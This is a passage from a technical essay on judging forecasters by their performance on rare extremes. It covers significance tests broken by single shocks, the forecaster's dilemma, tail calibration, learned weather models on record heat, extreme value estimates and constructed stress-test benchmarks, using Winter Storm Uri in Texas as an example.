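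The miscount also makes the failure rate seem much more precisely known than it is. If the ten failures were separate events, a standard 95% interval for the long-run rate would be 4.8 to 18.4 per 1,000 days. For a single event, the interval is 0.03 to 5.6 per 1,000 days, or roughly once a century to twice a year. A tester can avoid the mistake by grouping failed windows that share the same bad days and reporting each group as one event.

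### How one shock can defeat a test of average accuracy

The Diebold-Mariano test uses the daily loss differentials, so it counts each day once. But Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024) proved in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* that one large enough shock stops the test from detecting any difference between two forecasters, including the difference during the shock.

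The reason is easiest to see if the two forecasters have equal losses on every day but one. Let the record have $T$ days, and let the differential be $D$ on the day of the shock and zero otherwise. The average differential is $D/T$. The average squared differential is $D^2/T$, so for a long record the standard deviation is close to $D/\sqrt{T}$. The test statistic is then

$$DM\approx\sqrt{T}\times\frac{D/T}{D/\sqrt{T}}=1.$$

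A larger shock scales up the average and the standard deviation in the same proportion, so the statistic stays near 1 (or −1 if $D$ is negative) and never reaches the usual critical value of 1.96.

Iacone and colleagues proved the same limit for realistic records, in which the other differentials are noisy and the tester estimates a long-run variance. The limit requires the shock to grow faster than the square root of the number of observations. If the shock grows more slowly, its effect on the test disappears as the record gets longer.

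A large shock on one day can also hide a model's average lead over the remaining days. Suppose a model beats its baseline by 0.1 a day on average over 1,000 days, and the paired differences have a long-run variance of 0.69, as in the earlier examples. The table shows what happens if the model also wins by an extra amount on one day.

| Extra lead on one day | Average lead | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
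| 0 | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 0.13 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.10 | 1.1 |

The model's average lead grows from row to row, but it is no longer statistically significant in the last two rows. A differential of 200 is more plausible under squared loss, where an error 15 times the usual size counts 225 times as much.

In a revised version of the paper, Iacone and colleagues showed that the pandemic had this effect on a comparison of US output forecasts. They compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters' median estimate of the current quarter's growth with a deliberately weak benchmark that always predicts zero growth. The errors below are root mean squared errors in percentage points, and negative test statistics favour the survey.

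| | 2000 to 2019 | With the first three quarters of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey error | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Benchmark error | 1.29 | 1.94 |
| Survey error as a share of benchmark error | 47% | 40% |
| Diebold-Mariano statistic (critical value about 2.3) | −5.8 | −1.8 |
| Fluctuation test, window of 10% of the record (3.4) | −4.8 | −3.7 |
| Fluctuation test, window of 30% of the record (3.0) | −5.4 | −2.4 |

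Adding the three quarters improved the survey's relative accuracy, but the Diebold-Mariano test no longer detected a significant difference. Neither did the fluctuation test with long windows. With short windows, the fluctuation test still detected one, probably because the shock filled three of the about eight quarters in a window. In simulations modelled on these data, the Diebold-Mariano test detected the survey's advantage in only 0.5% of runs, although the advantage was present in every quarter.

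Iacone and colleagues recommend other methods for finding such shocks, including the MAX procedure, which compares the largest differential in a recent period with the largest in the earlier record. If nothing has changed, the largest differential is equally likely to fall on any date, so it has a 3/83, or 3.6%, chance of falling in the last three of 83 quarters. For the GDP forecasts, the largest differential was 96.8 in 2020, compared with 6.0 in the previous twenty years. This shows that 2020 was exceptional, but not which forecaster would do better in the next crisis.

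### Leaving the shock out

Their main advice is to leave short periods of extreme instability out of the pooled test. This makes sense for someone who wants to know which forecaster is more accurate in ordinary times. The answer is clear from the 80 quarters up to 2019, and adding three more quarters only obscures it.

Excluding a shock from the evaluation doesn't help someone who has to act during it. If a forecaster's loss is 1 on each of 999 days and 2,000 on the remaining day, that day accounts for two thirds of the total. A grid operator who left it out would ignore most of the harm. In the GDP comparison, the survey's lead was also largest in the excluded quarters.

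An operator therefore needs both a pooled test on ordinary days and a separate entry for each shock, with its dates, each forecaster's loss and, if possible, the cost of the decisions that followed. With only one or two shocks, significance tests can't show how the forecasters would compare in future ones, so these entries are better presented as case histories. As with regime labels, the tester should choose which events to exclude from the pooled test before seeing the errors.

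### The forecaster's dilemma

Even when the record contains more than a few extreme days, comparing forecasters by their average error on those days alone can make the worst forecaster look best, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed in *Forecaster's Dilemma*.

Lerch and colleagues compared three forecasters in a simulation where each outcome is the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster uses the predictable part and the variance of the noise. The unconditional forecaster uses only the long-run distribution of outcomes. The extremist uses the same information as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Lerch and colleagues scored 10,000 forecasts from each, first on all outcomes and then on the highest 5%.

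| Forecaster | Absolute error, all outcomes | Absolute error, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Selecting high outcomes also selects positive noise, the same bias that affects regime labels based on actual demand. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high and so slightly closer.

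Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster judged only after disasters does best by always predicting one. They cite the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, but the scientists' acquittal became final in 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives an everyday example, a shop that reviews its demand forecasts only when the strawberries sell out by midday.

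The distortion is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. If the noise is small, the perfect forecaster also wins on extreme outcomes.

### Scores that emphasise the tail

A weighted score can concentrate on extremes without this bias, but it needs forecasts in the form of probability distributions. The most common score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and let $\mathbb{1}\{y\le z\}$ be 1 if the actual outcome $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. Then

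$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{y\le z\}\right)^2dz.$$

Lower scores are better. The CRPS is a proper score, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe in. The threshold-weighted version calculates the same integral only over values above a threshold $r$:

$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_{r}^{\infty}\left(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{y\le z\}\right)^2dz.$$

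The tester still scores every day. If the outcome stays below $r$, the integrand is $(1-F(z))^2$, which penalises any probability the forecaster gave to values above the threshold. A forecaster who always predicts disaster therefore scores worse on every quiet day. In the simulation, with $r$ at the 95th percentile, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018, the unconditional forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

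The weighting restores the correct order, but it can't make up for a lack of extreme days. Lerch and colleagues drew data from a normal distribution and compared that distribution with a heavier-tailed one, adjusting the sample size so that about five observations fell in the tail. For thresholds far out in the tail, tests using weighted scores detected the wrong distribution much less often than a test using the unweighted logarithmic score (minus the logarithm of the probability density given to the outcome). The two distributions also differed in the middle, so ordinary days helped to tell them apart, and the weighted scores ignored most of that evidence. If two forecasts differed only in the tail, the comparison would depend entirely on the few extreme days.

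### What no score can guarantee

Even with unlimited data, scores have a limitation in the tail. Suppose daily demand deviates from its expected value with a standard deviation of 1, except on one random day in 1,000, when the standard deviation is 10. A forecaster that doesn't account for these high-variance days always issues a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Under this forecast, demand would exceed its expected value by more than 5 about once in 9,500 years, but it actually does so about once in nine years.

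The forecaster's expected CRPS is only 0.0003% worse than that of someone who knows the true distribution. Counting only values above 5 raises the disadvantage to about 0.02%, which is still too small to detect in any realistic record.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that every proper score has this weakness in some form. Let $G$ be the true distribution and $F$ one with a heavier tail. Someone who forecasts a mixture, with a small weight $\lambda$ on $F$ and the rest on $G$, gets the tail wrong however small $\lambda$ is. But if $\bar S(A,B)$ is the expected score of forecast $A$ when outcomes follow $B$, the mixture's expected score exceeds that of the true distribution by at most

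$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\left[\bar S(G,F)-\bar S(F,F)\right].$$

The term in brackets doesn't depend on $\lambda$, so the penalty goes to zero as $\lambda$ does. The logarithmic score would give the forecaster who ignores wild days a heavier penalty than the CRPS does. But a forecaster who predicts one wild day in 1,000 when there are none worsens an expected logarithmic score of 1.42 by at most 0.001.

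Weighted scores can still rank forecasts at thresholds that outcomes pass fairly often, but the theorem means that nearly equal scores are not evidence of nearly equal tails. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) showed that using several scores together doesn't solve this problem, and proposed checking the tail directly.

Their method has two parts. The first compares how often outcomes exceed a high threshold $t$ with how often they should according to the forecasts:

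$$\text{occurrence ratio}=\frac{\text{number of outcomes above }t}{\sum_i\left(1-F_i(t)\right)}.$$

If 1,000 forecasts each give a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, about 10 outcomes should exceed it. If 15 do, the ratio is 1.5, and the forecasts understate the risk by a third. The second check is whether those 15 outcomes exceed the threshold by as much as the forecasts imply. A forecast is tail calibrated if it passes both checks as the threshold rises. A forecast that is well calibrated overall can still fail them.

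Allen and colleagues applied the checks to one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations in 2017 and 2018. They corrected the output of a physical weather model once with a logistic distribution and once with a generalized extreme value distribution, which has a heavier tail. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better, but its tail was much too light. It clearly failed both checks at 10 and 15 mm of rain, while the extreme value version was close to calibrated. Choosing by CRPS would have meant using the forecast that was unreliable for heavy rain.

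The method needs many exceedances. The 15 mm threshold is roughly the 99.5th percentile, which leaves about 400 of the 81,548 forecasts. Many of those 400 must come from the same storms, but the statistical tests treat them as independent. A sample of this size is enough to check forecasts of rain that a station gets every few months, but not of a flood that comes once in a generation.

*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) suggests adding a measure of the tail's miscalibration to the training loss. This could correct a tail that is too light at thresholds the training data reach, but it adds no information about events the data don't contain. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating rare events can take large samples even when a suitable score exists.

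### Learned weather models and record heat

Weather data are unusually good for testing forecasts of extremes because thousands of places have partly separate weather and some set records every year. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2026) found that learned weather models underestimated both the number and the intensity of record-breaking extremes, especially for heat. A physical model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) did better.

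A few months later, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion using probabilistic forecasts, in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. The earlier studies had mostly tested learned models that give a single value. Developers train such models to minimise squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely a record. ECMWF's high-resolution forecast is a single simulation of how the weather could develop, which may be above or below that average.

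Wessel and colleagues found that on more than 80% of record-breaking occasions, this simulation was hotter than the average of ECMWF's own ensemble, a set of simulations with slightly different starting conditions. Scoring only the records therefore favours this simulation, much as it favours the extremist.

A like-for-like test compared two learned models that issue many possible outcomes, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's ensemble, both raw and after a standard statistical correction. The test used temperatures over land in 2022 and counted a value as a record if it exceeded every value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and time of day. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if not). The first and last columns are for forecasts three days ahead, and the missed records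 are for forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.

| Forecast | Brier score for records, improvement on raw ECMWF | Records hotter than every ensemble member | Records observed per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The raw ECMWF ensemble missed about two records in five entirely. The statistical correction reduced the misses to the level of the learned models, but it also predicted about 40% more records than occurred. Only the learned models missed few records and predicted roughly the right number.

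This answers the criticism of learned models in general, but a single-valued learned forecast will still be too mild on most record days. The test also covers only one year, and one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring places, so the test contains far fewer separate events than records.

These records are also less extreme than they sound. In an unchanging climate, the hottest value in 2022 for a given place, month and hour would have a 1 in 40 chance of beating the previous 39 years, and warming raises that chance. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so if a model is trained on the whole globe, its training data probably include similar heat.

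In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues trained one version of the learned weather model FourCastNet on all the data and another without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. Both were about equally accurate for global weather, so the average score did not reveal that the second could not forecast Category 5 storms properly. It had not learned to extrapolate from weaker ones. Versions trained without the strong storms from only one ocean basin kept some skill there, apparently by learning from the other basins.

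Newer models do better on real cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two models in operational use, GenCast and FGN, improved on ECMWF's ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than globally. But the intensities they predicted stayed close to those in ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather used to train them, even after further training on more detailed data. ERA5's coarse grid makes the strongest storms too weak, so the models probably learned to underestimate them too. Unlike Sun's experiment, this test didn't remove strong storms from the training data, so it can't show whether the newer models would extrapolate better.

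A storm can also be rare because of its path. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, a learned model, predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physical models overall, but did worse than them on the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. However, testing only on storms that turned favours any model that often predicts turns. A fairer test would also count the turns each model wrongly predicted.

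### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

Statisticians have a method for estimating the probability of events beyond the record. Extreme value theory uses the moderately extreme days, of which there are more, to infer the shape of the tail. Its most common form is the peaks-over-threshold method. For many distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold $t$ follow approximately the same family of curves, called generalized Pareto distributions:

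$$P(Y>t+x)\approx P(Y>t)\left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ measures the typical size of the excess, and the shape $\xi$ determines how fast the tail thins out. When $\xi$ is positive, the tail is heavy, and very large values are much more likely than under a normal distribution. When $\xi=0$, the last factor becomes $e^{-x/\sigma}$, and when $\xi$ is negative, outcomes have a maximum. The differences in loss between the two value-at-risk methods mentioned earlier have a tail index of 1.5, which corresponds to a $\xi$ of 0.67 and a very heavy tail.

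To apply the method to a forecaster, the tester fits the curve to its largest errors. Suppose a load forecaster's error passed 5% of demand on 40 separate occasions in ten years, or four times a year, and never reached 15%. The tester fits a scale of 1 percentage point and a shape of 0.2. An error above 15% is 10 points over the threshold, so the expected number per year is

$$4\times\left(1+\frac{0.2\times10}{1}\right)^{-5}=\frac{4}{243}=0.016,$$

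or about one in 60 years. Counting windows could never have produced this estimate, because no window contains such an error.

The estimate is uncertain, though, because with 40 exceedances the standard error of the shape parameter is about $1.2/\sqrt{40}$, or 0.19. The table holds the scale fixed and varies the shape by about one standard error in each direction.

| Shape $\xi$ | Average time between errors above 15% |
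|---|---|
| 0 | 5,500 years |
| 0.2 | 61 years |
| 0.4 | 14 years |

A proper analysis would also let the scale vary, which would change the figures somewhat but leave the range wide. An operator can plan for an event that comes every 14 years and ignore one that comes every 5,500, and 40 exceedances are too few to tell which it is. The exceedances also have to come from separate events. If half of them came from a single month of lockdown, the tester would again be counting one event several times. The usual remedy is to keep only the largest error from each cluster.

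The method's most serious assumption is that the tail doesn't change, so future extremes come from the same process as the moderately bad days in the record. This is reasonable for, say, a frozen load model's errors in cold spells, where a severe spell is much like a mild one. Refitting the model changes the distribution of its errors, and so does a warming climate. Statisticians can let the tail's scale or shape depend on time or temperature, but they then have more parameters to estimate from the same few exceedances.

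A new kind of shock breaks the assumption completely. A curve fitted to the French load model's errors before March 2020 might describe how large the errors could get on a holiday, but not during a lockdown. In the example with one wild day in 1,000, a record of 1,000 days has a 37% chance of containing no wild day. If it contains none, every exceedance comes from the ordinary distribution, so the fitted tail will be far too thin, and nothing in the data will show it. To study events that are plausible but missing from the record, a researcher has to construct them, as Hakim and Agrawal (2026) did in *Gray Swan Factory* by altering the starting conditions of a real hurricane.

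## Testing with constructed failures

Instead of waiting for the next disaster, a tester can alter ordinary data in a specified way and measure how a forecaster's error grows with the severity of the change. Developers of self-driving cars already test on constructed traffic situations. In a position paper from October 2026, Zhao and colleagues propose doing the same for forecasting and call it scenario-grounded stress testing.

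An ordinary test case consists of a context $X$ and an outcome $Y$. A stress-test case has five parts:

$$(\tilde X,\ \tilde Y,\ \Theta,\ \phi,\ \delta),\qquad \tilde X=\phi(X;\Theta),\qquad \delta=\kappa(\Theta).$$

The operator $\phi$ is the procedure that alters the data, and $\Theta$ contains its settings, such as a 20% rise in demand lasting four days. $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ are the altered context and outcome. If the failure affects only the input, $\tilde Y$ is simply $Y$. The severity $\delta$ is a single number calculated from the settings, and it has to increase as the failure gets worse. The tester then reports the expected loss of a forecaster $f$ for each setting,

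$$\text{eval}(f,\Theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(f(\tilde X),\tilde Y\right)\mid\Theta\right],$$

which gives a curve of error against severity instead of one average. Zhao and colleagues want the settings to be quantities that a specialist would recognise, such as the length of a heatwave, and to describe a cause that the tester can combine with others. They sort failures into four families:

| | One series | Several series |
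|---|---|---|
| Short event | A spike or dip that starts, peaks and fades | Series that normally move together stop doing so, though each looks normal alone |
| Lasting change | A new regime, with readings missing | A failure that spreads from one series to others |

### Why independent noise is too mild

Researchers often test robustness by adding random noise to each reading or deleting readings at random. Zhao and colleagues argue that this can't represent real events, because independent errors have no onset, peak or decay.

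Suppose a forecaster relies on the average of the last 24 hourly readings. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 MW changes that average by only about 1 MW, because most of the noise cancels out, whereas a faulty meter that adds 5 MW to every reading changes the average by the full 5 MW. Deleting readings at random is also a mild test. If each reading independently has a 10% chance of going missing, the chance of losing all 24 readings on a given day is $10^{-24}$, so the test will practically never include a day-long outage.

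The argument is sound for independent noise, but Zhao and colleagues also reject richer noise models. Correlated noise can build up over days and affect several series at once, and an operator with randomly chosen settings is itself a kind of noise model. The practical advantage of a constructed failure is that the tester knows its settings and can trace a rise in error to one of them.

### Winter Storm Uri

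According to Zhao and colleagues, load forecasting models with low test errors faced record heating demand, frozen power plants and sensor outages during Winter Storm Uri in Texas, and these conditions together caused a blackout that lasted days.

The official account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an inquiry by FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid. Between 8 and 20 February 2021, 1,045 generating units in Texas and the south central United States failed, lost output or could not start. Grid operators had to cut off 23,418 MW of demand, 20,000 MW of it in the area run by ERCOT, the main Texas grid operator. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died.

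The inquiry also compared forecasts of peak demand on 15 February with an estimate of what that peak would have been without the cuts. MISO South is the southern part of a neighbouring grid.

| Forecast made | ERCOT error | MISO South error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days ahead | −9.0% | −17.9% |
| 4 days ahead | −4.6% | −15.2% |
| 3 days ahead | −4.1% | −12.5% |
| 2 days ahead | −0.4% | −5.7% |
| 1 day ahead | −0.05% | −1.2% |

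The day-ahead load forecasts were therefore nearly right, and the blackout came from a shortage of supply. FERC and NERC found that plant owners had overestimated how much their units could generate in the cold. Stress-testing the day-ahead load forecaster would have missed the main problem, but testing the forecasts of available generation might have found it.

The earlier errors may still have mattered. It was a holiday weekend, and plants had better options for buying gas if they knew by early Friday, three days before the peak, that they would have to run.

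The small day-ahead error shouldn't be taken literally, because meters couldn't record the demand that operators had cut off. If cuts reduce metered demand from 76,800 MW to 56,800 MW, a perfect forecast of demand without the cuts looks 35% too high. ERCOT (2021) reported a day-ahead error below 3% for February, but only after excluding the five days of cuts.

### A heatwave with a failed meter

Suppose a town uses 100 MW every day, 60 MW in the north and 40 MW in the south, with a meter for each part. In the scenario, a heatwave raises demand in both parts by 20% from day 3 to day 6. The southern meter fails when the heatwave starts, and the software keeps repeating the meter's last reading. The forecaster reads days 1 to 4 and predicts days 5 and 6.

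| MW | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demand | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Northern meter | 60 | 60 | 72 | 72 | | |
| Southern meter | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | | |
| Altered input (total) | 100 | 100 | 112 | 112 | | |
| Altered target | | | | | 120 | 120 |

The heatwave changes both the input and the target. The failed meter changes only the input, since the town still needs the power. A forecaster that averages the last four days predicts 106 MW and misses by 14 MW. One that repeats the last day predicts 112 MW and misses by 8 MW. Varying the size of the rise gives the following errors in MW:

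| Rise in demand | Averaging, heatwave only | Averaging, both failures | Repeating, heatwave only | Repeating, both failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 5 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| 20% | 10 | 14 | 0 | 8 |
| 30% | 15 | 21 | 0 | 12 |

The failed meter does no harm in ordinary weather because its last reading is still correct. The repeating forecaster handles either failure alone but not both together, so a tester who tried one failure at a time would have missed the problem.

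An operator can compare these errors with the available reserves, for example when setting the limit for a deployment gate. With 10 MW in reserve, the averaging forecaster becomes inadequate when the heatwave raises demand by more than about 14%, and the repeating forecaster at 25%.

Real demand also varies from day to day. If that variation is independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error in ordinary weather is $1.25\sigma^2$ for the averaging forecaster and $2\sigma^2$ for the repeating one. Averaging reduces noise but delays the response to a real change, so the averaging forecaster is more accurate in ordinary weather and less accurate in the heatwave.

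### TS-Fault

In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (June 2026) looked for this kind of reversal in 21 forecasters, from simple statistical rules to foundation models. Their benchmark applies four kinds of fault at five levels of severity to six public datasets. Each of the 120 combinations has 20 pairs of contexts, and each pair has one clean context and one faulty one. The forecasters read 336 time steps and predict the next 96.

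| Fault | Change to the input |
|---|---|
| Shock | One series has a spike or brief shift, which is also displaced in time |
| Broken dependency | Related series respond to an event with the wrong timing, size or sign |
| Regime change with gaps | Trend, level and seasonal pattern change, and blocks of readings go missing around the change |
| Cascade | A faulty sensor's error spreads to other series, which then lose readings too |

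The benchmark places each fault where it should do the most damage, such as near a change in the data or where hiding the readings would most alter a reference model's forecast. Its results therefore show how forecasters perform when faults are badly timed.

The table shows mean squared errors for seven of the forecasters, and the median percentage rise in that error under each kind of fault.

| Forecaster | Clean | Faulty | Shock | Dependency | Regime | Cascade |
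|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 | 6% | 0% | 15,300% | 465% |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 8% | 1% | 87,200% | 10,200% |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.2 | 11% | 2% | 38,000% | 3,400% |
| GRU | 0.680 | 0.78 | 0% | 0% | 26% | 23% |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.78 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 8% |
| TCN | 0.874 | 7.4 | 0% | 0% | 900% | 57% |
| Repeating the last value | 1.238 | 129.5 | 0% | 0% | 27,400% | 2,100% |

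Zhao and colleagues class shocks and broken dependencies as faults in the observations. These raised no forecaster's median error by more than 18%. The other two kinds of failure, which they class as faults in the mechanism behind the data, increased the squared error at least tenfold in 884 of 1,250 cases.

The percentages exaggerate the damage in two ways. First, they use squared errors, so TimesFM's 87,200% means its typical error was about 30 times as large. Second, they divide by the clean error, which can be very small. TimesFM's squared error under faults was similar on the Electricity dataset (214) and ETTh1 (234), but it had risen by a factor of 2,090 on Electricity and only 334 on ETTh1, because the clean error was about 0.10 on Electricity and 0.70 on ETTh1. Still, the small denominator doesn't fully explain the three foundation models' poor results, because their errors under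 faults were also the highest in absolute terms.

Dividing by the clean error matters more for the benchmark's main claim, that accurate forecasters are less robust. The rank correlation between clean accuracy and robustness was −0.544, with robustness measured by the median percentage rise in error. But dividing by the clean error makes an accurate forecaster look fragile even if its accuracy is unrelated to its error under faults. Ranking the 21 forecasters by their average error under faults instead gives a correlation with clean accuracy of about +0.05, so accuracy on clean data did not predict accuracy under these faults.

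The robustness ranking has another weakness. Half of the 120 combinations are faults in the observations, which do little harm, so the median falls at the border between mild and severe cases. TCN ranks first, although its average error under faults was more than nine times that of LSTM. Repeating the last value ranks fourth, although its error under faults was the fourth highest.

### Faulty input, unchanged outcome

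Every TS-Fault test keeps the outcome from the original data. The regime-change fault therefore only imitates a new regime, and a forecaster that follows the apparent change scores badly. After a real change, such as a lockdown, following it would be correct.

This probably explains much of the ranking. If a fault raises the context but not the target, a forecaster that rescales its input, as Chronos-2 does, raises its forecast too, and the whole shift becomes error. LSTM and GRU keep their internal values between −1 and 1, so extreme inputs can't push their forecasts very far. A forecaster that ignored its input would have perfect robustness by this measure.

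TS-Fault is thus useful evidence of how forecasters handle corrupted data, but not of how they handle real regime changes. Keeping the outcome unchanged also weakens the argument that new faults protect a benchmark from pretraining contamination, because a model that has memorised the original series might still recall what came next.

### Altering the outcome as well

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) change both the context and the outcome. Their benchmark, CaFE, takes real series from GIFT-Eval and fev-bench that show one of eight features, such as a trend, a changing seasonal pattern or dependence on another series. It strengthens that feature by random amounts and discards cases where the change is too small to measure or breaks a rule, such as a ban on negative values.

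CaFE measures ordinary forecast error and also how well the forecast follows the change:

$$\text{response error}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum(\Delta\hat y-\Delta y)^2}{\sum(\Delta y)^2}}.$$

Here $\Delta y$ is the change in the outcome and $\Delta\hat y$ is the change in the forecast. If the alteration adds 10 to every outcome and the forecast rises by 6, the response error is 0.4. If the forecast does not change, the response error is 1.

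Zhang and colleagues then tested whether these scores help choose a model for real data. They held out groups of related datasets and used the rest to recommend three models for each feature. A recommendation succeeded if one of the three models was the best on unaltered, held-out series with that feature.

| Basis for choosing three models | Successes out of 211 |
|---|---|
| Overall error on unaltered data | 138 (65.4%) |
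| Error on data with the feature strengthened | 140 (66.4%) |
| Response error for the feature | 145 (68.7%) |

The best of the new scores succeeded only seven more times than the ordinary average, an improvement that Zhang and colleagues call modest. It could be due to chance, since the difference of 3.3 percentage points would have a standard error of about 4.6 if the successes came from separate samples. The methods were tested on the same cases, so the true standard error is probably smaller. The gain might also come from choosing a model for each feature, which the overall average doesn't do, rather than from the altered data.

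For trends, the response error did worse than the ordinary average, with 22 successes out of 39 compared with 25. Straight-line extrapolation had the lowest response error, but CaFE creates the trend test cases by making a straight line steeper. Real trends often flatten out, so a model that follows them more cautiously may forecast better.

Zhang and colleagues generated the altered data ten times, and the average correlation between model rankings was 0.987 for short horizons. The random settings therefore make little difference to the rankings at those horizons, but all ten versions start from the same real series and use the same rules.

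### Objections to invented scenarios

A constructed failure may be unlike anything that happens in practice. In TS-Fault, the forecaster that repeats the last value had an average squared error of 129.5 under faults. If the data are measured in standard deviations, as is usual for these datasets, the last reading was typically about 11 standard deviations away from the values that followed. A range check would probably catch many such readings before they reached a forecaster.

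Zhao and colleagues reply that a scenario is realistic if it has the structure of a real failure, whether or not it ever happened, and that recorded failures are too few to test on. This is reasonable, but the structure still needs checking. A tester could apply a lockdown scenario to French demand from before March 2020 and see whether the load model's error is close to the 4.83% it had in the real lockdown. A very different error would mean the scenario left out something important.

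Designers also leave out scenarios they don't imagine. NBC DFW reported that demand during Uri far exceeded ERCOT's worst-case forecast for that winter. Nine months later, according to S&P Global (2021), ERCOT's most extreme scenario for the next winter was 72,772 MW, about 5% below the storm's estimated peak. Zhao and colleagues say that including all four families ensures that no major class of failure is missing, but the families are broad enough to include almost any failure, so a few examples from each can still miss important ones. A tester can instead search for the smallest alteration that makes a forecast miss by more than the available reserve. Banks call this a reverse stress test. The tester no longer has to guess how severe a scenario should be, but still has to choose what to alter.

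A severity curve doesn't show how often each severity occurs. In TS-Fault, N-BEATS is more accurate than LSTM on clean data but far less accurate under faults. With the benchmark's mix of faults, LSTM has the lower average squared error if faults affect more than about 1.3% of forecasts. An operator can't learn from the benchmark whether faults are that common in practice. Maintenance records may give the frequency of sensor faults, and extreme value theory can be used to estimate the frequency of weather events rarer than those on record, though with wide uncertainty.

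Some altered outcomes have no true answer. In the heatwave example, the designer decided that the heat would last until day 6. If it had ended on day 4, demand on day 5 would have been 100 MW. The averaging forecaster would then have missed by 6 MW and the repeating one by 12 MW, which reverses their ranking. The context doesn't show which ending is right. The tester can score both, or ask for a probability distribution, but then has to decide how likely each ending is.

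Once the scenarios are public, developers can also train for them. When Zhang and colleagues trained Chronos-2 only to reduce its response error, that error fell by 21% on series left out of the training, but its forecast error on the altered data rose by 12%. Training it to reduce both errors lowered both. Zhao and colleagues suggest publishing the types of failure but keeping some combinations of settings secret. This would work only until developers had submitted enough models to infer those combinations.

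### What the historical record adds

Real events include connections that a designer would be unlikely to think of. FERC and NERC found that during Uri, some of the power cuts meant to protect the grid hit gas facilities that supplied fuel to power stations, which reduced the grid's electricity supply. A scenario that only raised demand and shut down some plants would have missed this effect. Historical windows also give at least a rough idea of how often failures happen.

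But the historical record contains each event at only one severity, with all its causes mixed together. Testers can't rerun February 2021 with the same cold and fewer frozen power plants, or learn from that month alone how the load forecasts would have done if the temperature had fallen another five degrees. In a constructed scenario, they can vary those conditions one at a time and give every forecaster the same storm.
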